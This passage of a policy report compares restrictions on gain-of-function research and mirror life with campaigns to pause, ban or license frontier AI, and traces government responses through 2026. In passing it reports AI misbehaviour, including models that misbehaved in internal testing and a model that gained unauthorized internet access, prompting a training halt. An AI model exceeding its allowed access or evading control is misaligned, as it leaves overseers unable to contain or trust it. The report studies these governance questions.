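| December 2017 | Health department funding for enhanced pandemic pathogens | Conditional limit | No |
| May 2024 | Federal funding for a wider range of risky research | Conditional limit | No |
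| May 2025 | Federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research | Moratorium, with a ban in some countries | No |
| July 2026 | Federal funding for dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research | Two-tier approach | No, but some institutions must report it |

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement policy came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The government may not fund research that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the research could also seriously harm society. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls this the first explicit prohibition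 on such work.

A second tier covers research that might produce one of the seven outcomes. Agencies can fund it after an independent body of officials and experts reviews it, but the researchers must first change the experiment to keep it out of the banned tier. Researchers cannot get a banned experiment approved by strengthening containment alone. This is the main difference from the position of Scientists for Science, who thought that safe facilities mattered more than the choice of experiment.

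Still, the line between the tiers depends on judgment. A footnote says that reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible damage. If they count the benefits before deciding whether an experiment is "dangerous", the ban will partly work like a conditional limit. The health department's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), promises "a single, clear standard", but Lipsitch told a reporter that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). He had cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, according to Harvard Chan School.

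Gronvall thinks the government intends to discourage all research on infectious disease. The penalties are likely to make researchers somewhat more cautious, since anyone who fails to report dangerous results can lose current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for five years. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) says the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officials told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports a similar worry among experts about preparedness. Critics made the same arguments in 2014, but many more laboratories now have a reason to make them.

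Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to explain how they would apply the policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until then. A week after the deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks rules for researchers, still listed the policy among future changes and advised institutions to watch for guidance. In practice, the 2025 suspension apparently still applied to those NIH projects in late November.

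### Limits on money and limits on research

None of these policies makes gain-of-function experiments illegal. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all such research would take an act of Congress. A company or foundation can still fund it, unless another law applies.

Some laws apply no matter who funds the research. Federal rules on "select agents" require anyone in the United States who holds certain dangerous pathogens to register, and require approval for some experiments on them. In 2021 the government extended these rules to certain hybrids of the SARS and Covid viruses. Florida went further in 2023 and banned research likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen anywhere in the state, though it probably gave up little, because it was not a centre for this kind of work.

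A 2022 case showed how much the source of funding matters. That October, Boston University scientists described a hybrid coronavirus they had made, and NIH asked why it had not heard about the work in advance. The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself. Karmella Haynes, a member of the federal advisory board, said a policy covering everyone would be ideal but that enforcing one was beyond the board's role (Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022)).

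The 2026 policy partly closes this gap. Universities that take federal life-science money must check all their research and report any dangerous gain-of-function work that others fund. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, though refusing may count against them if they apply for funds later. Most leading American universities depend on federal grants, so the risk of being denied funding puts much more pressure on them than on private companies.

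Other governments have mostly chosen conditional limits that apply to the research itself. Britain requires laboratories to notify a regulator before working with genetically modified organisms and to get consent for the riskiest work. Canada licenses laboratories that handle human pathogens. China's biosecurity law of 2021 sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires approval for the riskier kinds. In Germany, the national ethics council recommended a binding law in 2014, but the government largely left oversight to committees that the research organizations set up. These countries did not copy the American funding ban, but privately funded scientists in Britain and Canada must meet legal requirements that do not apply in much of the United States.

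It is hard to say whether American restrictions drove the work elsewhere. The Boston case shows that scientists can do sensitive experiments without direct federal support, but nothing suggests that the university paid for them to avoid the rules. Funding limits can also apply abroad, as they did when American money supported Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam. The United States loses that leverage when it withdraws its money, as it now must from countries of concern. A laboratory in China that loses an American grant can continue the work under Chinese rules, with no duty to report to the American government. The new reports from universities should eventually provide better evidence about private funding at home, but they will reveal little about work that moves overseas.

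### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. Proteins, for instance, consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror organism would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one yet, but Glickstein (2026) suggests in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in ten to 30 years.

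In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The scientists asked colleagues not to create mirror organisms, and funders not to support attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue because some could make long-lasting drugs.

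Inglesby co-wrote the paper with others including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. Berg had also stopped his own work in the 1970s, but he expected to resume it, while the mirror-life authors doubted that any laboratory precaution would be good enough. The lack of an established industry also helped, because only a few scientists had careers that depended on mirror organisms.

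*Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, describes how the idea of halting work on mirror life spread quickly. Many participants at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 supported a halt, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium later that year. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life would be a very bad idea.

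Scientists agree much less about what else to restrict. A mirror ribosome, the machinery a cell uses to build proteins, could mass-produce mirror-image drugs, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. As with research cloning, developing the useful application means developing part of the technique for the forbidden one. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict the research, while others think a ban is premature because the organisms are so far off and the danger is theoretical. Mirror bacteria might struggle to find food they can digest, for example. But each new tool developed in the meantime would leave less work for anyone who wanted to ignore a later ban.

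The American policy of July 2026 puts creating mirror organisms in its banned tier, so federal agencies cannot fund it. The policy does not mention mirror ribosomes, so reviewers would have to decide whether building one might lead to a mirror organism, and how soon. 虎嗅网 reported that, as of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research, so a privately funded laboratory could still legally attempt it in most places.

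## Why do groups worried about frontier AI disagree over pauses, bans and conditions?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. No leading laboratory did so. FLI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) cited human cloning and gain-of-function research as technologies that society had already paused. Both precedents are weaker than they sound, because nobody could clone a person reliably and the American pause on pathogen experiments covered only federal funding.

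Groups with similar fears have since asked for an open-ended prohibition, a list of forbidden uses, licences, or a treaty with inspectors. Many people have signed more than one of these demands, so the wording shows the disagreement more clearly than the lists of signatories do.

### Six demands

The 2023 letter covered only the largest training runs, and companies could go on selling the systems they already had. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the pause to last at least six months and to be "public and verifiable", with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. On 31 March, FLI suggested a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), and admitted that the reforms it wanted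 would take longer than six months.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition has no fixed time limit. It would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, called this a moratorium, which is more accurate than "prohibition" because the restriction would end once those conditions were met.

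A month earlier, two European-led organizations had launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. The organizers left the choice of red lines to negotiators but gave examples, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. They define a red line as a prohibition that applies under any circumstances, yet one of their examples is conditional, because it would forbid AI systems from replicating themselves only "without explicit human authorization".

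The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) repeats the prohibition on superintelligence and adds conditions for other AI. These include off-switches, safety tests for chatbots, independent review of highly autonomous systems before development, and legal liability for developers.

ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies lawmakers in Britain, North America and Germany, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence outright. Its founder proposes a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), under which each country would ban development at home, and members would monitor one another and use sanctions or export controls against non-members. He repeated the call for a ban that September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), urging governments not to wait for "another warning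 shot".

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article.

| Demand | Trigger | Scope | Duration | Verification | What ends it |
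|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | The largest training runs | At least six months | Required, but with no method | Time, ideally with shared safety rules in place |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | A forbidden use or behaviour, still to be negotiated | All advanced AI providers | No limit | Audits by an international body | Nothing stated |
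| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Superintelligence only | No limit | None described | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Training above a computation limit, or restricted research | Large training runs, AI chips and some research | Possibly decades | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers | Proven safety methods and controls on misuse, among other possible conditions |
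| Pro-Human Declaration, March 2026 | Developing superintelligence or certain dangerous designs | Superintelligence, with conditions on other AI | No limit | Independent oversight, without details | For superintelligence, the same two conditions as in 2025 |
| ControlAI's calls, June and September 2026 | Developing superintelligence | Every country, starting at home | No limit | Monitoring of chips and data centres | Nothing stated |

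### Turning superintelligence into a number

Inspectors can enforce a ban only if they can tell when it has been broken, which they could not do for a ban on superintelligence itself. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and no laboratory could safely test for that capability. Their proposed treaty therefore regulates the computation used to train a model. It prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Under the treaty, companies could keep using models like it but could not train another one from scratch.

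Under the draft, anyone could own up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, without inspection. Running at half their top speed, 16 chips would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for prohibition, but about two weeks to reach 10²², the threshold for needing approval. A small group could therefore hide a training run that needed approval, but would struggle to hide a prohibited one.

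Better algorithms would gradually make any fixed limit on computation ineffective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start, or about 60 times what DeepSeek-R1 took. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms. Its drafters call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They expect this to require monitoring thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, which is much more intrusive than anything in the 2023 letter.

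They cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for stopping a technology in advance, but say its rules would not be strict enough for AI because they do not stop anyone from testing a blinding laser or making one by accident.

### Could anyone meet the exit conditions?

Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he thinks governments would have to set up an approved institution to build it, which would give the technology to the same bodies that control armies and police. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for a book by MIRI's leaders, replies that their treaty would forbid governments to build superintelligence too. That answers Ball's worry while the ban lasts, but the draft treaty lists a "globally-monitored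 AI development project" among its possible conditions for lifting the ban, which is close to what he predicted.

Scientists might still agree that a method is safe before anyone uses it on superintelligence, if it has worked for years on weaker systems. The draft treaty suggests this kind of track record. But its drafters believe that the hardest problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, success with weaker systems would be little evidence that a method is safe for superintelligence, and the moratorium would in practice be a ban.

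Some supporters of a prohibition describe it as a very demanding licence. *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, an anonymous summary of a debate with Ball, attributes this view to FLI's Max Tegmark. On this view, the law would not mention superintelligence but would require companies to show that a system could not escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons, much as drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe. The requirement would be a conditional limit for companies that could meet it and a ban for the rest. The summary is a weak source for Tegmark's exact views, but the position would explain how FLI can ask for both licensing and prohibition.

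### The case for conditions

Supporters of conditions want restrictions to tighten as evidence of danger appears. In September 2023, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, a set of if-then commitments. The company promised to add safeguards if a model reached a stated level of dangerous capability, and to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It based the levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens.

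Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, called if-then commitments "pauses done right". He argued that a six-month pause ends whether or not anyone has solved the problem, while an if-then commitment specifies what a company must do before it continues. Companies may also accept a future restriction more readily than an immediate one, and governments could later turn the commitments into law.

Other supporters saw the policies as second best. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea, wrote that October that a global, well-enforced pause would reduce risk further, but governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger. Holden Karnofsky, the former head of a large funder of AI safety work, also said he would choose a worldwide pause if the decision were his. Both men disagreed with the pause campaigners more about politics than about the ideal policy.

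Critics thought the policies let the companies decide too much. Siméon Campos, who ran a French risk-management group, objected that Anthropic had not said what probability of disaster it would accept, so nobody could judge whether its safeguards were adequate. He also complained that by using the word "responsible", the company assumed what it had to prove.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against a pause in 2023. She said that safety work depends on experiments with the best models, and that chips would keep improving during a pause, so companies could make a sudden leap when it ended. An open-ended treaty has no fixed end date, but the same leap could follow if the treaty collapsed. The MIRI draft lets manufacturers go on making chips under supervision, so a government that broke away might have far more computing power than it had when the treaty began. Scher and colleagues acknowledge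 that this could leave other countries little time to respond.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which goes further than a test of one ability. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them. The developer has the burden of proof, but the result depends on who reviews the argument and whether that reviewer can refuse permission, a power that licensing gives to a government.

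The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a gap in the usual version of this approach, testing models before release. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed company experiments that led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites. The models had not been released, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. MacCarthy and Beier want legal standards for development and testing as well.

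### What happened to the promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies pledged to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. Some later acted on such thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model would help people make biological or similar weapons, so it added stricter security and filters. These measures cost money but allowed the company to release the model.

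Keeping a promise to stop requires a company to give up much more. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while less careful ones continued. This may be true, but the risk was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company had presented the commitment as a restraint on itself, then removed it without needing anyone's permission, as the Pentagon did with its 1% rule for cluster munitions.

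That August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. Its framework said it would halt further development of a model that reached that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had also dismantled the team that judged whether its models crossed such thresholds. Being unable to rule out these capabilities is not the same as finding them, so OpenAI could argue about whether the commitment applied, a question an outside regulator might have resolved differently.

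OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training in August. From 20 September to 1 October, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. OpenAI said in November that it had resumed with tighter containment and now requires safety cases. These pauses show that a leading company can stop some work without collapsing, but they lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when the danger had passed.

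On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited the February decision and accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. These groups are unlikely to agree on a remedy, so the statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for a ban.

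### Risk estimates and trust

People who expect a catastrophe have reason to want a stricter rule. MIRI's leaders think that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, and their treaty is the strictest proposal. Among less certain people, higher estimates of the risk don't consistently go with support for stricter rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of 20% from Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who advised FLI on the pause letter, and one of 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

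Suppose two campaigners both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. They agree that a ban would cut it to 2% but has only a 10% chance of adoption, so the expected reduction in risk is 1.8 percentage points. They also agree that conditions have a 50% chance of adoption. The first campaigner thinks conditions would cut the risk to 14%, an expected reduction of three points, and so asks for conditions. The second thinks they would cut it only to 18%, an expected reduction of one point, and so asks for a ban. The numbers are invented and ignore any effect that one campaign has on the other, but they illustrate how people who agree about the danger can make different demands because they disagree about how well precautions would work.

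Trust in companies affects that expectation. In 2023 FLI thought the laboratories would like a pause but felt unable to stop while others continued. Its view was much harsher by September 2026, when Aguirre (2026) wrote in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that companies had lost control of their products and that daily incidents showed "they cannot be trusted to self-regulate".

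Distrust of companies is a better argument against voluntary promises than against conditions in general. Aguirre, FLI's president and chief executive, asked governments for licensing in the same statement. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, says in an endorsement on ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* that the risks "cannot be left to voluntary commitments from corporations". She asks for an international agreement, which could contain bans or conditions. A campaigner who prefers a ban must also doubt that a regulator could make conditions work. MIRI's researchers doubt this because they think nobody, including regulators, knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

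### Rivals and warning signs

FLI said in 2023 that a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both were right at the time, a six-month pause would have used up a small part of the United States' lead in 2023 and all of it in 2025.

Fear of rivals led Anthropic to abandon its unilateral promise and MIRI to ask for a treaty with worldwide enforcement. This fear therefore better explains whether a group will accept restrictions on one country or company than whether it prefers a ban or conditions. A company can lose its lead under conditions as well as under a ban, for example if a licence takes a year to get.

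Amodei still wanted a slowdown if others joined in. In September 2026 he published an essay arguing that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace (Foster, 2026, *AI leaders call for a slowdown*). OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI backed his call for a slowdown, and Washington rejected it. Amodei had also urged Washington to hold China back, and China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering" (Linford, 2026, *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook*). It is hard to persuade a country to join a slowdown when the proposal also treats it as an opponent. MIRI tries to avoid this problem in its draft treaty by giving the United States and China equal vetoes on the council that would run it.

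The groups also disagree about whether anyone will notice the danger in time. An if-then commitment assumes that tests will detect a dangerous ability before it causes serious harm. In an essay for TIME, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, partly because a laboratory could cross a critical threshold without noticing. He thought the letter asked for too little, though he preferred its pause to none.

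The record since then partly supports both sides. Companies noticed growing abilities in biology and hacking, and sometimes acted before they were certain. But in 2026 OpenAI could not say whether its model had reached the highest danger level, and companies discovered some failures only after their systems had acted on other people's computers. Companies can act on uncertain results by treating a danger they cannot rule out as the trigger. But models will reach that point more often as they improve, and the conditions will come to resemble a pause.

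Training the best models now takes huge data centres and chips from a few suppliers, which inspectors and satellites can track. Miotti fears that within a few years training them will need so little equipment that nobody could monitor it. A group that believes this has reason to ask for a ban before it has proof of danger, because enforcement may be impossible by the time proof arrives.

### Money and staff

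Some of the best-known defenders of responsible scaling policies had ties to Anthropic. Hubinger worked there, and Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to its president, later joined the company. FLI has been funded largely by a cryptocurrency donation that Vitalik Buterin made in 2021, so it does not need an AI lab's goodwill. This fits the theory that organizations with fewer audiences to please can make more radical demands. But Karnofsky had said he would prefer a global pause, which is unexpected given his tie to Anthropic.

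People with ties to AI companies sometimes support prohibitions. The signatories of the red lines call include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's security chief and the Chinese developer Z.ai. They gave up little by signing, because the call did not specify the red lines and praised company frameworks as early versions of them. The list of signatories describes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser to xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. He has said he takes a one-dollar salary and no shares, which makes a financial motive for the statement against Anthropic unlikely, though its readers should still know about the connection.

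Several of these groups called for bans even though few of their staff came from earlier disarmament campaigns, so a group does not need that background to call for a ban.

### Critics who start from present harms

The first footnote of FLI's 2023 letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days, the four objected that FLI had focused on imaginary future minds and neglected harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted regulation to make companies disclose how they built their systems and answer for the results. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a similar complaint and thought a pause was the wrong remedy.

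FLI replied that it also cared about present harms and that the two concerns were compatible. In principle they are, but the proposed pause would have done little about discrimination or fraud, because existing models would have stayed on the market. Most if-then commitments have the same limitation, because their thresholds concern weapons, hacking and loss of control, and a chatbot that harms a teenager would not trigger them.

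The 2026 declaration partly addressed this criticism by including rules on children's safety, personal data, labelling and addictive design. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists among its supporters the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, as well as ControlAI and PauseAI. A teachers' union has good reason to support limits on chatbots for children, even if it has little reason to campaign over training thresholds. Signatories endorse only "the spirit" of the principles, so signing is weak evidence that an organization would fight for the ban on superintelligence.

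### Groups that changed their demands

MIRI spent most of its history on technical research into making AI safe. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. It made an international halt its main political goal. This fits the explanation based on beliefs about safe use, since MIRI asked for a halt after losing hope in its own safety research.

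FLI called for a six-month pause in March 2023, for licensing that October in a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice, and for an open-ended prohibition in 2025. In September 2026 Aguirre proposed combining licensing with criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Four days later, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. Such limits are narrower than a ban on superintelligence but would affect companies sooner, because they already use AI to do AI research. FLI attributed the urgency to the summer's incidents, but the declaration's long list of conditions probably comes from the need to attract unions, churches and parents' groups.

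Campaigners have also become more optimistic about what governments might accept. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no political will for their treaty, and proposed reaching it in stages, starting with transparency. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). ControlAI reports that more than 125 British lawmakers support its campaign, but Miotti describes them and their Canadian counterparts as wanting binding limits "up to a ban", so some may want much less than he does.

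Polls may overstate public support for an enforceable ban. The site of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that 69% of respondents agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists think it is safe and the public strongly supports it, while 9% disagreed. It is hard to object to waiting for safety and public support, so a question that mentioned inspectors, restricted research or higher prices would be a better test.

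Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported the declaration, joined with other non-profits on 12 November 2026 to sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites executives' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A judge can act without a vote in Congress or an agreement with China, but a court order would not bind a laboratory in Beijing. The plaintiffs must also persuade the court that the companies are breaking existing law, and the warnings are better evidence that executives foresaw a danger than that they acted illegally. If the case succeeds, company lawyers will have a strong reason to advise executives against giving such warnings.

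## What have governments done since the calls to pause or ban frontier AI?

FLI's 2023 letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies did not quickly agree to pause. No government did, and companies kept training larger models. Elon Musk signed the letter in March and announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing in May that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. That happened to match the letter's request, but OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and Altman had criticized the letter for lacking technical detail.

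Many governments have responded with hearings, summits and declarations. Some have adopted conditional rules that companies must obey. Governments have rarely stopped a company from building a model or offering it to the public, and then only briefly.

Italy used privacy law to impose a halt of this kind within days of the letter. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing a recent data leak, the lack of age checks and doubts about OpenAI's legal right to train on personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The regulator let the service return after the company added an age check and gave people a way to object to the use of their data.

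### How much did the 2023 letter achieve?

Governments became more active soon after the letter. The White House summoned the heads of AI companies in May 2023 and got voluntary safety promises from seven companies in July. In October, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a rule that President Trump repealed in January 2025. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models.

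The best evidence that the letter contributed comes from Brussels. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the AI Act, replied to it publicly. They shared some of its concerns but thought parts of it alarmist. They promised rules tailored to powerful general-purpose models and asked for an international summit, but did not support a pause. The letter probably gave the negotiators a reason to write stricter duties, but EU governments had already put general-purpose AI into their own draft of the Act in December 2022.

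The evidence from Washington is weaker. Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, testified at the Senate hearing in May, and senators asked the witnesses about a pause. This shows the senators knew about the letter, but they would probably have held a hearing anyway, since ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million users within two months of its launch and Altman was asking Congress for a licensing agency. Britain had announced a taskforce on such models in mid-March, before the letter came out.

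A second statement also makes it hard to isolate the letter's influence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a major speech that September. Politicians could quote it more easily than FLI's letter because it contained no demand to stop anything.

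The clearest reference to the letter in an official text came three years later, in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes FLI's 2023 letter and its 2025 statement on superintelligence in two of the 16 entries in its findings, most of which quote technology executives. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that required the government to approve AI products before release, protected workers' incomes, kept electricity bills down and gave local communities a veto over construction. Sanders used the FLI texts to support a demand that also drew on public anger about jobs and power bills.

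### Conditional rules in Europe, America and China

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Companies that offer general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk". Companies that offer these models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, secure the models and report serious incidents. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training at a tenth of the Act's 10²⁵ threshold.

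The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine companies that break them. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not these duties. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, so the Act allows a halt, but only after a company has failed to meet the conditions.

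The EU AI Act requires companies that make AI models to report serious incidents. But as LawAI, a legal research institute, points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning products built around a model. A company could therefore dispute whether it has to report a model that misbehaves during internal testing, as several models did in the summer of 2026.

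Advocates shaped legislation more directly in California, where the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting could be more dangerous.

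Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The state cannot use the law to stop a release. It can penalize a company for ignoring its framework, but the company may rewrite the framework if it explains the change. So in February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, the law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

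New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this rule and brought the law close to California's, and she signed it that December. Both states kept the disclosure requirements and dropped the provision that could have prevented a release.

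China's rules come closer to a licence. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Regulators published the draft in April 2023, soon after FLI's letter, but they had issued similar rules on deepfakes months earlier, and much of the text concerns political content. According to the newsletter techieray, China also added AI governance duties to its Cybersecurity Law in an amendment that took effect in January 2026. Companies that meet the censors' requirements can train models of any size.

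### How Europe's biometric ban acquired exceptions

European campaigners had more success with a ban on one use of AI. From 2020, a coalition of digital rights groups called Reclaim Your Face demanded an end to biometric mass surveillance, such as street cameras that compare every passing face with a police watch list. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 prohibited the police from identifying people this way in real time, with broad exceptions. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to remove the exceptions, so the campaigners briefly had almost the text they wanted.

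National governments wanted their police to be able to use live facial recognition, and the final text needed their agreement too. The compromise of December 2023 restored three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They need approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours.

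For these three purposes, the ban works as a conditional limit. It still differs from an ordinary licensing system because police may use the exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it, so a government that does nothing keeps the full ban. The Act also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, with no exception for the police. European police forces could give up this practice more easily than live searches for a terrorist.

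### The American order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Techieray reports that authorities in Britain, Japan and South Korea responded within weeks with statements, a task force and a security committee. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the American order to the same announcement.

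Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump disliked "certain aspects" of it and that his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him. The Next Web describes the draft's 90-day review as mandatory, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes it as voluntary. The account in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) also fits a voluntary review.

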